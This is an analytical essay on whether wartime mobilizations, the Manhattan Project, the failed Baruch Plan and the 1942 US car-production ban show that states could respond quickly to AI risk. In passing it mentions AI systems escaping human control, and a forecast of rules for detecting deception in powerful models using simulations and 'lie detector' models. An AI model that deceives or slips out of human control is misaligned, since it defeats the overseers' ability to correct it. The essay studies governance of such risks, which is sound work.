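# Wartime and emergency mobilizations as precedents for a rapid state response to AI

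## The claim that states act fast once the stakes are clear

In a mobilization, a state rapidly redirects money, people, industry or law towards one urgent aim. The standard examples come from the Second World War, when the United States built the first atomic bombs through the secret Manhattan Project and converted much of its civilian industry to war production. The usual peacetime examples are the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty limiting the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and the public rescue of failing banks in 2008.

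The idea that governments look slow until a danger becomes plain, and then move, offers some comfort to people who worry about AI. Two papers make more specific versions of this argument. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020) suggested that governments might fund human-level AI on the scale of the nuclear weapons programme if they fully understood its implications. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) looked instead to Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that helped deliver Covid-19 vaccines within a year, when five to ten years is typical. The paper granted that the programme's goals had little in common with AI safety, but treated it as proof that governments can act fast and deliver safely when the risk is high.

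The worry concerns frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, and frontier developers, the companies that train them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), such a model learns patterns from very large amounts of data and can then write text and code, answer expert questions or operate a computer, and developing a leading one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. People can misuse a model, for instance to attack computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. Humans could also lose control, which the report defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. A third risk is destabilising competition between states. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes how an American national project to build AI far smarter than human experts would probably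 alarm other governments, and how the rush would leave little time to be cautious or notice problems.

### The argument and the people who dispute it

Set out in steps, the hopeful argument runs as follows:

1. States have mobilized quickly when the stakes of an emergency became clear to them.
2. The stakes of advanced AI will become clear while there is still time to act.
3. AI resembles the earlier emergencies in the ways that made the fast responses possible.
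4. So states will probably respond to the dangers of AI in time.

Premise 1 hides an ambiguity. The famous cases establish that states have sometimes mobilized quickly, whereas the conclusion depends on their usually doing so. The argument also relies on all three premises at once. Someone who gave each a 70% chance, and treated them as independent, should put only about 34% on all three being true. (The conclusion could still come true for other reasons.)

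Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (November 2023) defended something close to premise 2 against people who already took the dangers of AI seriously. Barnett argued that many of their stories about the future rested on "the assumption of an inattentive humanity", in which society fails to notice dangerous AI approaching and no substantial safety rules arrive unless a small group of worried insiders intervenes. Barnett traced this assumption to an older picture in which a few programmers in a basement create an AI that improves itself within weeks or hours, leaving governments nothing to react to until it is too late. Barnett thought this very unlikely, because companies were releasing their models on a large scale and capabilities would grow noticeably over years, so people would see the failures of weaker systems first. Barnett also drew on Stefan Schubert's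 point that harm from a new and poorly understood technology would make people fear what came next, whereas an oil spill is a familiar sort of accident.

Barnett's evidence was mostly the events of 2023: President Biden's executive order on AI, a British summit on AI safety, a statement in which prominent scientists warned of extinction, an open letter asking for a pause, and hearings in Congress. All of this happened while AI had done little harm, and Barnett took it as a sign of how strongly people would react to more harm. Barnett gave a 60 to 90% chance that, before 2035, the United States would adopt AI safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulation, or to question a separate "lie detector" model about it. On the betting site Manifold, a market on nearly the same question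 stood at 82% on the undated page *Will the US regulate AI development by end of 2025?*

The forecast supports the conclusion less than it may appear to. Barnett predicted that rules would exist, but did not claim that they would catch every deception. The forecast could also be right and the response still late, if dangerous systems arrived in 2030 and the rules in 2033. Barnett's own doubts were about the quality of the rules, and Barnett warned in the post of hasty, badly designed regulation, giving the American copyright law of 1998 as the example. In an April 2024 note in *Quick takes*, Barnett leaned further towards optimism about AI and away from heavy regulation.

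Some of the 2023 evidence has also weakened, because the early attention Barnett predicted did not reliably last. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, notes that the first summit led several countries to found AI safety institutes, but within two years the British and American ones had new names and the summit had replaced "safety" with "action" in its own. *People will try to make ASI*, an essay in dialogue form, adds the repeal of Biden's order and the failure of a Californian safety bill.

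Barnett was arguing partly against Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had claimed in 2017 that no event would ever make it common knowledge that the time to act on AI had come. In *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2025) reject premise 1 as a general rule. They write that "Humanity isn't great at responding to shocks" and regard it as a fantasy that a large enough shock will bring the world to its senses. Covid-19 did not lead governments to ban the riskiest virus research, and after the attacks of September 2001 the United States overthrew the largely unrelated government of Iraq. They also dispute premise 2, because they expect the warning signs from AI to remain ambiguous.

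Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison of AI with spaceflight counts against premise 3. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers could trace the probable causes to particular wires and a leaky cooling line, and they built a spacecraft that worked. The two argue that AI developers cannot yet trace a model's bad behaviour to its causes, so they would learn less from a disaster.

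Much of the disagreement between Barnett and these two critics is about what counts as a response. Barnett counts hearings, summits and orders as the beginning of one. Yudkowsky and Soares, who want governments to stop the development of superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks), see the same record as indifference. They accept that politicians might use a minor AI catastrophe to push through a ban, provided that people in government had prepared for it beforehand.

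Even a government that acts fast once the stakes are clear won't necessarily act cautiously. *People will try to make ASI* argues that signs of danger can serve as arguments for going faster, so that the right country gets powerful AI first. A state that reasoned this way would mobilize quickly and make the danger worse.

### Kinds of response and measures of speed

It therefore matters what a mobilization is for. A state may respond to an emergency by *building* something new, such as the atomic bomb, wartime aircraft or a vaccine, by *restraining* an activity, as the Montreal Protocol did with ozone-damaging chemicals, or by *rescuing* a failing system, as governments did with the banks. Building and rescuing mostly bring money to the firms involved, but restraint takes a profitable activity away from somebody, who is likely to object.

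Of the four usual precedents, only the Montreal Protocol is a case of restraint. Yet the dangers of frontier models mainly call for restraint, whether on developers, their customers or rival governments. Building some things would also help, such as defences against cyberattack or tools for inspecting models. But a record of building things quickly is weak evidence that a state can make powerful firms stop.

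How fast a state appears to act also depends on the starting point. *Time from warning* runs from the first credible expert warning to the first large or binding state action. *Time from trigger* starts later, at the event that made the danger hard to deny. Suppose scientists warn of a hazard in year 0, a disaster strikes in year 15 and a law follows in year 16. The state acted one year after the trigger but sixteen years after the warning, so an account that starts with the disaster will make the response sound quick.

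A fast response after a triggering event may be enough if society can recover from the danger. If it cannot, a fast response helps only when the trigger is a *warning shot*, an event that makes a larger future danger vivid without itself being a global catastrophe. Without such an event, governments have to act on warnings alone, and they face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks accumulates slowly, so acting early may entrench measures that do not work, and waiting for proof may leave society exposed.

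### Policy windows and the features to test

In a 1984 book, John Kingdon proposed what became a standard account among political scientists of why a shock sometimes leads to action but often does not. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* (DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis) counts it among the most widely applied frameworks in the study of policy. Kingdon described three separate streams in government: problems competing for attention, proposals that experts and officials have worked out, and politics (elections, public mood and pressure from interest groups). A *policy window* is a short period in which a recognised problem, a ready solution and favourable politics coincide. Attention can move on before anyone has designed a solution, so the proposal often has to exist before the crisis.

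According to *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026), Thomas Birkland found in 1998 that a disaster's effect on policy depends on its setting, including how clear its causes and harms are and whether organised groups are ready to use it. A place on the agenda does not guarantee a law. Later scholars distinguished the policy window for getting a proposal considered from the window for getting it adopted, when vetoes and party numbers matter. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) notes a similar pattern in writing on the years around the first atomic bombs, when radical plans for controlling a new technology were briefly taken seriously but mostly failed.

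The phrase "the ways that made the fast responses possible" in Premise 3 is vague until those ways are named. Three are natural candidates when the danger is one that states must restrain. The first is a *clear threat*, meaning that the deciding officials accept that the danger exists, where it comes from and roughly how large it is. The second is *identifiable actors*, meaning a known and limited set of firms or states whose conduct has to change. The third is *measurable compliance*, meaning that outsiders can check, with numbers or inspection, whether those actors do what they agreed to do.

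The histories suggest two more conditions for fast action. One is that the people who bear the burden of a response must find it tolerable, perhaps because a substitute exists or because the state pays. In research on policy windows, Signé similarly lists technical feasibility and acceptable budgetary cost among the conditions that make a proposal more likely to succeed. The other is that authority and plans already exist. *Standing authority*, meaning legal power to act that predates the emergency, saves the months or years that a new law would take. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* describes Operation Warp Speed as running through existing departments with altered mandates and without new legislation.

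Chesterman doubts premise 3 on the first of these features. The Montreal Protocol shows that swift international action is possible, but action on climate change remains difficult despite a fairly clear scientific consensus. AI moves faster than climate change, and there is no such consensus about it.

### What a list of successes cannot show

People remember the Manhattan Project because it succeeded. A list of remembered successes cannot show how often states succeed, and it can mislead readers about why they do. Suppose experts give credible warning of 40 emergencies, and states respond fast to 8, all of which involve a clear threat. States respond to the other 32 late or not at all. The table shows two versions of this invented history.

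| | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| Fast response, clear threat | 8 | 8 |
| Slow or no response, clear threat | 24 | 2 |
| Slow or no response, unclear threat | 8 | 30 |
| Share of all emergencies met fast | 20% | 20% |
| Share of clear threats met fast | 25% | 80% |

In both histories, anyone who studies only the 8 successes sees a clear threat followed by a fast response every time. The success rate looks like 100% when it is 20%. The reader also can't tell from these 8 cases whether a clear threat makes fast action likely, as in history B, or leaves the chance at one in four.

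Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, found this error in research on rapid economic growth. Researchers had studied Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, noticed that all five kept unions under tight control, and concluded that repressing labour helps an economy grow. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries from 1 to 4 on labour repression and compared the scores with growth between 1960 and 1982. Repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth among East Asian countries alone, but only 7% across the wider set, where the slope was slightly negative. Slow-growing countries repressed labour just as often. Geddes said the test was too simple to disprove the theory, but the wider set gave no evidence for it.

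In the East Asian result, choosing countries by region amounted to choosing them by growth, because the region was growing unusually fast. Choosing examples from a world war may likewise amount to choosing cases of mobilization, since a state fighting a total war has already begun to redirect its money and people. Comparing the wartime successes with emergencies that states handled badly, such as climate change and Covid-19, can show whether the features of the fast cases were missing from the slow ones. It can't provide a success rate, because the failures are hand-picked too.

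Natural disasters allow a test that isn't limited to cases chosen because the state succeeded. In *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change*, Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues (2021) examined whether, among 85 countries, those that had suffered more frequent or more severe disasters than usual between 2007 and 2011 improved their disaster policies more between 2011 and 2015. About 74% of the countries reported some improvement, but its size had almost no relation to the disasters, and the slight tendency was for countries hit harder than usual to improve less. Chile and Japan, two rich countries with similar disaster impacts relative to their own past, reported very different amounts of policy change. The governments graded their own progress, which weakens the evidence, and floods and storms are familiar dangers on a far smaller scale than a world war. Still, the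 result counts against any simple rule that shocks produce reform.

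## 1939 to 1946: the Manhattan Project and the failure to control the bomb

The Manhattan Project is the most famous example of a state building something new quickly, and several proposals for a national AI programme borrow its name. In 1946 the American government also tried to restrain the new technology by placing atomic energy under international control, but it failed.

### From the first warning to a decision

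In December 1938 the Berlin chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium nuclei broke into two roughly equal pieces when neutrons struck them. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch calculated that this splitting, which Frisch named fission, released a great deal of energy. It also released more neutrons, which might split further nuclei in a chain reaction. If unchecked, this could cause a huge explosion.

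Refugees warned the American government about the atomic bomb, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010). Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to the United States, helped Albert Einstein draft a letter to President Roosevelt in August 1939. Einstein wrote that extremely powerful bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research. Roosevelt, preoccupied with events in Europe, did not hear the letter's contents until 11 October. He then set up an Advisory Committee on Uranium, which met within ten days. The committee made its first grant, of $6,000, in February 1940.

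Part of the delay that followed occurred because physicists did not yet know whether a bomb was feasible. They did not establish until March 1940 that uranium-235, which makes up only about 1 in 140 atoms of natural uranium, is the form that fissions readily. A bomb would need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody could test for one without samples rich in uranium-235. The best laboratory instrument of 1940 would have taken 27,000 years to separate one gram. In 1939, Enrico Fermi, who was leading the American work on chain reactions, saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb."

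Poor organisation also caused delays. In 1939 and 1940 university scientists did most of the work, largely with money from private foundations. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's new wartime research organisation from June 1940, also had to attend to radar and anti-submarine weapons. When physicists complained in early 1941 that the Uranium Committee was too slow, Bush asked the National Academy of Sciences for a review. The Academy reported in May that a bomb was unlikely before 1945, and discussed bombs only in connection with slow neutrons. In a second review in July, it promised no immediate applications.

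Britain had meanwhile given a group of scientists, codenamed the MAUD Committee, the narrower task of finding out whether a bomb was possible. The committee began in the spring of 1940, and by July 1941 its draft report estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough, that existing aircraft could carry the weapon, and that it could be ready in about two years. The British started later than the Americans and finished sooner, which suggests that at least some of the American delay was avoidable.

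Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt on 9 October 1941. Roosevelt told him to find out as fast as possible whether a bomb could be built and at what cost, but not to begin production. An American committee broadly confirmed the British conclusions in November. Roosevelt approved its report in a handwritten note of 19 January 1942 that began "V. B. OK", according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*.

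| Step | Months after Einstein's letter |
|---|---|
| First grant of $6,000, February 1940 | 6 |
| Roosevelt orders a fast research effort, October 1941 | 26 |
| Roosevelt approves the report on a bomb, January 1942 | 29 |
| Roosevelt approves full-scale plants and about $500 million, December 1942 | nearly 41 |
| First test of a bomb, July 1945 | 71 |

About two years and five months therefore passed between the warning and the first large action, if the approval of January 1942 counts as that action. If only the commitment to build the plants counts, the gap was almost three and a half years. The project's famous speed came in its last stage, the two and a half years between December 1942 and the test.

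The time from trigger to response is harder to measure here because no atomic disaster prompted the decision. The closest trigger was the MAUD report, a set of calculations, which Roosevelt acted on in less than three months. The Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor two months later brought money and urgency, but Bush had already started. This partly supports the hopeful view that officials can respond to an expert argument before any harm occurs. However, they did so when most of Europe was at war and they suspected Nazi Germany of building the bomb.

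### How the project bought speed

During 1942 Bush arranged for the Army's Corps of Engineers, which knew how to build large plants, to take over most of the work. The Army created the Manhattan Engineer District on 13 August. Its cautious first commander put off buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted at once. On 17 September the Army gave overall command to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon. Within two days, Groves moved to secure the site.

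Groves could also get scarce materials ahead of almost anyone else. Wartime officials ranked military orders by urgency, and manufacturers had to fill them in that order, under powers that Congress had begun to grant the president in June 1940. Manhattan District (1947), the project's own history of its priorities, records a fairly ordinary rating of AA-3 in July 1942. The planners matched the project's overall rating to that of other war construction to avoid attention. But from 26 September the project could assign the top rating, AAA, to any order that needed it. When copper for the magnets ran short, the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury and wound it into coils instead.

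The most expensive way of saving time was to build several solutions at once. A bomb needed either nearly pure uranium-235 or plutonium, an element that forms when ordinary uranium absorbs neutrons. In May 1942 the project's scientific leaders were considering four routes:

- the electromagnetic method, which sends charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field that bends the lighter ones more sharply;
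- gaseous diffusion, which pushes uranium gas through thousands of porous barriers that the lighter molecules cross slightly more easily;
- the centrifuge, which spins the gas so that the heavier molecules move outwards;
- the pile, an early nuclear reactor, which makes plutonium that chemists can then extract.

They could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four methods. In November, Groves and a military committee dropped the centrifuge, whose parts kept failing, and moved the others to full-scale construction without the usual pilot plants. On 1 December 1942, Groves told the chemical company DuPont to begin designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Fermi's team produced the world's first self-sustaining chain reaction.

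Experts changed their rankings of the methods so often that pursuing several at once looks justified. The MAUD Committee had dismissed every route except gaseous diffusion, while many American scientists at first favoured the centrifuge. American reviewers also ranked gaseous diffusion first in late 1942, but Groves reduced its role the following year because nobody could make a good enough barrier, and by mid-1944 even the British had given up on it. A government that had backed one method in 1941 could easily have chosen badly. The bomb tested in New Mexico and the one dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium, while the Hiroshima bomb used uranium.

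Skipping the pilot plants led to delays. The first electromagnetic units at Oak Ridge, the new town on the Tennessee site, started up in late 1943. Their vacuum tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust in the cooling oil short-circuited the magnets, so Groves shut the first unit down in December. Four units did not run together until April 1944, four months late. Estimates of the material needed for a bomb also kept rising, so Groves doubled the size of the plant and used the product of one process to feed another.

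Large companies built and ran most of the project. The engineering firm Stone & Webster designed and built the electromagnetic plant, Tennessee Eastman operated it, and Westinghouse, General Electric and Allis-Chalmers supplied equipment. DuPont's managers resisted at first, warning that the chance of mass-producing plutonium by 1945 was low. Given this industrial role, Wellerstein (2013), in *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, objects to treating the project as mainly scientific. Hanford, in Washington State, and Oak Ridge, the two sites that made the bomb material, received about 80% of the money, while the laboratory that designed the weapons, Los Alamos, received about 4%.

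Secrecy spared the Manhattan Project the delays of ordinary politics. Bush told Roosevelt in December 1942 that defending a request for funds before a congressional committee would ruin the secrecy, and the early money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. Officials rebuffed members of Congress who tried to investigate, and later let in a few politicians to approve the budget and keep their colleagues quiet. Gosling regards the secrecy as a blessing in disguise because it avoided political delays. Wellerstein emphasises the harm, including a cost that grew to five times Bush's original guess of $400 million without any public debate. Both are probably right, since the project moved fast because no one could say no, but its purpose also went unexamined. The secrecy also failed to keep out Soviet spies.

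### What it cost

The Manhattan Project's workforce peaked at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one American in a thousand. By the end of the war the project had spent about $2.2 billion. The Congressional Research Service (2009) put the cost at about $22 billion in 2008 dollars, spread over five years. In its most expensive year the project took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product (GDP). The Apollo programme also peaked at 0.4% of GDP, but that was 2.2% of federal spending.

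The Manhattan Project and Apollo differ because federal spending made up much more of the economy during the war. Dividing each programme's share of the economy by its share of federal spending implies that federal spending was roughly 40% of the economy at the Manhattan Project's peak, against about 18% at Apollo's. Roosevelt could hide $2 billion in a war budget that Congress had already accepted. A peacetime government would find it harder to hide such a sum, or to take the workers, copper and steel from other uses.

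### The mistaken fear of a German bomb

In 1942 the danger met the definition of a clear threat. Key officials accepted that a German bomb programme existed and thought it might well be ahead. They had reason to think so, since Germans had discovered fission and much of a leading Berlin research institute had been working on uranium since 1940. According to HistoryNet, the Germans also quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a useful material for reactors, after Allied attacks had damaged it. Houghton writes in a doctoral thesis on the subject that American intelligence believed the German project was significantly ahead of the American one.

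Germany was far behind in developing a bomb. By the end of 1942 the Germans had decided that a bomb was unlikely to succeed, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*, and they never built the industrial plants that one would have required. They had turned away from the bomb at about the time Roosevelt approved full-scale production to beat them to it. Groves sent the Alsos Mission to Europe to find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944 the team reached Strasbourg, where German nuclear scientists had been working, and found their papers. The mission's scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

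The American project continued after Germany surrendered in May 1945 and tested a bomb in July, under the codename Trinity. The bomb had begun as a deterrent against Hitler, but by then Groves and other leaders had come to assume that the United States would use it whether or not the enemy had one. In April 1945, *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945) described the purpose as winning the war sooner and keeping an American lead in atomic weapons. Some of the project's scientists in Chicago tried to start a discussion about using the bomb on Japan, but those in power did not take their proposals seriously.

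The original fear was reasonable on the evidence of 1941, when underestimating Germany might have been disastrous. But the episode casts doubt on the idea that a clear threat leads to a good response. Officials will act on a danger they believe in even if they have misjudged its size, and it is especially hard to check whether a rival is ahead when both sides work in secret. The programme continued after officials learned the truth about Germany. By then most of the money had been spent, the war with Japan was still going on, and the contractors and officers had a weapon almost ready.

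### The attempt to control the bomb

A few people thought about how to control the bomb before it existed. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Churchill and Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the project and begin negotiations. That September, Bush and his colleague James Conant warned that other countries could catch up within four years. But secrecy confined the discussion to a handful of people, and Wellerstein argues that, as a result, the United States ended the war without a coherent policy on atomic energy. In the language of policy-window research, Hiroshima opened a window before anyone had prepared a solution.

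The first diplomatic steps were still quick. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu 1972), a study for Congress, traces them from a declaration by the United States, Britain and Canada in November 1945, through Soviet agreement in December, to the United Nations General Assembly's creation of an Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946. The assembly voted without dissent, less than six months after the bombing of Hiroshima. The commission had to propose ways of eliminating atomic weapons, but it had no power to impose its proposals.

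The American plan to control the bomb began with a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official. Its members included Bush, Conant and Groves, who had helped lead the project to build the bomb. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired a board of consultants that advised the committee. The board included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos.

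The main difficulty for the planners of international control was inspection. The early steps in making nuclear fuel are the same whether a country wants electricity or bombs, so an inspector who found a uranium plant could not tell what it was for. The Acheson–Lilienthal report, published in March 1946, proposed that an international Atomic Development Authority own the uranium mines and run every dangerous plant. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its purpose. The authority would spread its facilities among several countries so that no single state could seize them all if the agreement collapsed. Part of the plan relied on treating nuclear fuel to make it useless for weapons, which turned out to be impossible.

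President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations, and Baruch changed it before doing so. On 14 June 1946 he told the commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead" (quoted in Williams, 2005). The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, made a counterproposal five days later. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) compares the three plans, which differed mainly as follows.

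| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventing secret bombs | International authority owns all mines and dangerous plants | Authority runs the most dangerous plants, and licenses or inspects private mining and refining | Ban on making or using bombs, with a UN committee to oversee it |
| Punishing violators | Relies on openness and cooperation | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Left to each country's own laws, and the veto stays |
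| Order of events | Authority first, then a phased transfer of American bombs and plants | Survey of Soviet resources first, American disarmament late | All bombs destroyed within three months |

The order in which each country would make concessions mattered most. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have revealed secret information about its resources at the start, while the United States gave up little until later and could have abandoned the process while losing little. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. Gromyko's plan shifted the risk to the United States, which would have destroyed all its atomic weapons within months and had to trust that nobody was secretly building new ones. Neither government could accept the other's first step because only the United States had bombs to give up, so no sequence of steps could expose both sides equally.

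The argument over sanctions drew more attention but was perhaps less important. Baruch insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council should be able to veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union refused because it expected to be outvoted there. Yet if a great power had broken the agreement, the only real sanction would have been the threat of war, with or without a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the veto probably had no strategic value.

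In December 1946 the Baruch Plan received ten votes, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think several causes were each enough to defeat the plan. Relations between the United States and the Soviet Union were deteriorating, and by mid-1946 both were negotiating largely for propaganda. The Soviet Union also hoped to learn about the American programme. Wu adds that the United States had sent most of its soldiers home, nearly 7 million from the Army by April 1946, so its leaders came to rely more heavily on the weapon they were offering to surrender. Better drafting might have removed one or two of these obstacles, though probably not all. Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome.

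Negotiations to control the bomb failed even though the destruction of two cities had made the danger obvious and very few states were in a position to build a bomb soon. The negotiators lacked a way to measure compliance that both sides trusted, and a set of obligations that both found tolerable. The wartime project had needed neither, because Roosevelt could order construction, pay for it and conceal it without the consent of a rival, or even of most of Congress.

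Atomic technology was much easier to restrict inside the United States than internationally. Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act in July 1946, less than a year after Hiroshima. It gave the government ownership of bomb material and made atomic facilities subject to licences, which Wu describes as an unprecedented intrusion into private enterprise. This is an example of a state restricting a dangerous technology quickly, but it was an easy case because the government had paid for the industry and there were few private owners to object. The act may have made the international talks harder, since it forbade sharing industrial information with other countries until Congress was satisfied that safeguards existed.

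Both countries continued their weapons programmes while they negotiated. American officials, who had earlier overestimated Germany, thought a Soviet bomb was unlikely before 1953. The Soviet Union, whose spies had been inside the Manhattan Project, tested one in August 1949, and the talks stopped that November. The number of atomic bombs rose from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 100 in 1949, and by 1959 there were over 10,000 nuclear weapons.

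## 1940 to 1945: turning American industry to war production

The Manhattan Project was a small, secret part of a much larger public mobilization. At the mobilization's peak, the United States was making considerably more munitions than Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union combined, as Landon-Lane and Rockoff note in *The Paradox of Planning* (1996). When Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December 1941, Roosevelt had been trying to rearm for a year and a half, but most of industry was still working for civilians. Admirers of the wartime production record tend to begin the story only with the attack.

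### The slow start

On 16 May 1940, six days after Germany attacked France and the Low Countries, Roosevelt asked Congress for an air force of 50,000 planes and the capacity to build 50,000 more each year. American factories could then build a little over 12,000 warplanes a year, so he was asking for about four times that capacity. The Army's air arm had only 1,200 bombers and fighters in 1939, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *FDR's Fifty Thousand Airplanes* (2009).

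Between the wars, military planners drafted several plans to put one administrator in charge of the war economy from the day war broke out. Roosevelt dropped the last of these, an 18-page document, in the autumn of 1939. Gropman's *Industrial Mobilization* explains that unions, farm groups and many of Roosevelt's own supporters opposed it, and that Roosevelt did not want the armed forces running the economy. The plan also assumed that mobilization would begin with a declaration of war, but the country was moving towards war gradually. Roosevelt instead created a series of agencies with overlapping duties and little authority. The planners' work was still of some use, since more than 90% of the Army's negotiated ordnance contracts went to firms they had surveyed in the 1920s and 1930s.

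Demand for cars was the strongest in years, and carmakers were reluctant to give up those sales. They sold 3.76 million passenger cars in 1941, and their total output, including trucks, was 8% higher than the year before, according to *1941 automobile industry* (2013). Those cars used materials that were needed for weapons. In 1939 the industry consumed 80% of the country's rubber, 18% of its steel and almost 10% of its aluminium, according to Time's *Autos Quotas in Detroit*.

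In July 1941 Leon Henderson, who ran the agency for prices and civilian supply, ordered carmakers to cut production. The Office of Production Management, where industrialists held most of the senior posts, insisted that the decision belonged to it. That month it tentatively ordered its own 50% cut for the coming year (*Non-Essential Industry*, Wanganui Chronicle, 1941). Roosevelt ended the dispute in August by transferring responsibility for civilian supply from Henderson to the Office of Production Management. Some limits took effect that month, but factories still built 256,000 cars in November.

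By the time of Pearl Harbor, American factories had finished only 1 in 12 of the more than 300,000 aircraft they would build between 1940 and 1945. Barely 5% of the period's defence spending had taken place, as Field (2025) points out in *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War*. The United States had introduced a military draft in September 1940 and begun sending arms to Britain and others under the Lend-Lease Act of March 1941, but neither had disrupted the civilian economy much.

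### The end of civilian car production

Japan attacked on 7 December 1941. On 2 January 1942 the Office of Production Management banned the sale of new cars and announced that civilian production would stop within weeks (Evening Post, *Turning Over to War*, 1942). Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January (EBSCO, *United States Begins Mobilization for World War II*) and put Donald Nelson, a former executive of the retailer Sears, in charge. The board nominally had power over the whole economy. Carmakers built 148,000 cars in January, 52,000 in February and 6,000 in March (FRED, *Automobile Production, Passenger Cars, Factory Production for United States*).

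The response was very fast measured from the attack on Pearl Harbor, but slow measured from the first warnings. The sales ban came 26 days after the attack and the War Production Board 40 days after it. But the board came 20 months after Roosevelt's speech of May 1940, and even that is a late date for the warning, since he was by then repeating what military planners had told him. Counting from August 1939, when Roosevelt asked a group of industrialists to review the mobilization plan, the delay was about 29 months.

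Other choices are defensible. If the German attack on France was the trigger, the government took 20 months to respond, or four if the draft counts as the first large action. But the draft addressed the shortage of soldiers, and fixing the shortage of weapons required changing what factories made.

The car ban is the part of this history that most resembles restraint, because the government stopped a large and profitable industry from selling its main product. But the manufacturers did not have to close, because the government replaced their civilian buyers and would pay all their costs. Car dealers had no such replacement, and they fought harder. *Government Bans U.S. Auto Production*, a later web account in the style of a 1942 newspaper, says that more than 400 dealers complained to a committee of the House of Representatives. The start of the production ban then moved from 15 January to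 2 February. The episode is weak evidence that a state could close a profitable industry just as quickly if it had nothing to offer in return.

### Sharing out steel, copper and aluminium

At first officials directed materials through the priority ratings that Groves later used for the bomb. Congress revived the power to issue such ratings in the Defense Production Act of 1950. The top rating was originally A-1, and such a system works only while few orders hold the top rating. But officials could avoid blame for a late contract by rating it A-1, and contractors with that rating passed it on to their own orders from suppliers. Soon A-1 was so common that it guaranteed nothing. In November 1941 officials split it into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later they added higher ratings on top. Landon-Lane and Rockoff call this process "priorities inflation".

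The armed services had ordered more than the country could make, and no system of ratings could have solved that problem. According to *Full Tide of War*, part of a 1946 history by the government's Budget Bureau, the services' programmes for 1942 came to about $60 billion that January, while the War Production Board's economists thought about $40 billion was feasible. Supply officers ordered too much and too early to be safe. Some shipyards held steel that they could not use for 18 months while the Navy urgently needed escort ships. During the summer and autumn of 1942, scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, stopped briefly because materials had run out.

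The board first tried to decide for itself how much material each plant should have. It required some 10,000 large contractors to report their needs and stocks, but it lacked the staff to process the reports. In November 1942 Ferdinand Eberstadt, an investment banker who had joined the board that autumn, announced a simpler scheme called the Controlled Materials Plan. It covered only steel, copper and aluminium, and it worked as follows:

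1. Each purchasing agency, such as the Army or the Navy, estimated how much of the three metals its programmes would need.
2. The board compared the total with the expected supply and gave each agency a share.
3. The agency cut its programmes to fit and divided its share among its main contractors.
4. The contractors passed portions on to their own suppliers, together with a number that served as a ration ticket.
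5. The mills filled the orders that carried these numbers and reported their shipments to the board.

In the fourth quarter of 1943, for example, the agencies asked for 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, 27.5% more than the board expected the mills to produce. The board allotted 16.9 million tons, still about 10% more than it expected, possibly because it wanted to keep the mills under pressure. Anyone who cheated risked a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

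Many historians have treated this plan as the turning point of the production effort, because munitions output rose by 78% between 1942 and 1943. Landon-Lane and Rockoff examined monthly figures and found that the plan came too late to be the turning point. Munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Using statistical tests, they dated the main acceleration to January 1942. Metals were also no longer very scarce by the time the plan was in force. In the third quarter of 1943, the agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had received.

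Landon-Lane and Rockoff think the earlier delay was mostly the time needed to build factories, and that firms did much of the coordinating themselves as they rushed after government money. They compare the mobilization to the California gold rush of 1849. Their evidence is strong against the claim that Eberstadt's plan caused the surge, but weaker against the idea that central control helped at all. The board had already pressed the Army to cut its 1942 programme from $62 billion in February to $31 billion in November, and those cuts may have relieved the shortages before the plan began.

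### Plants, contracts and prices

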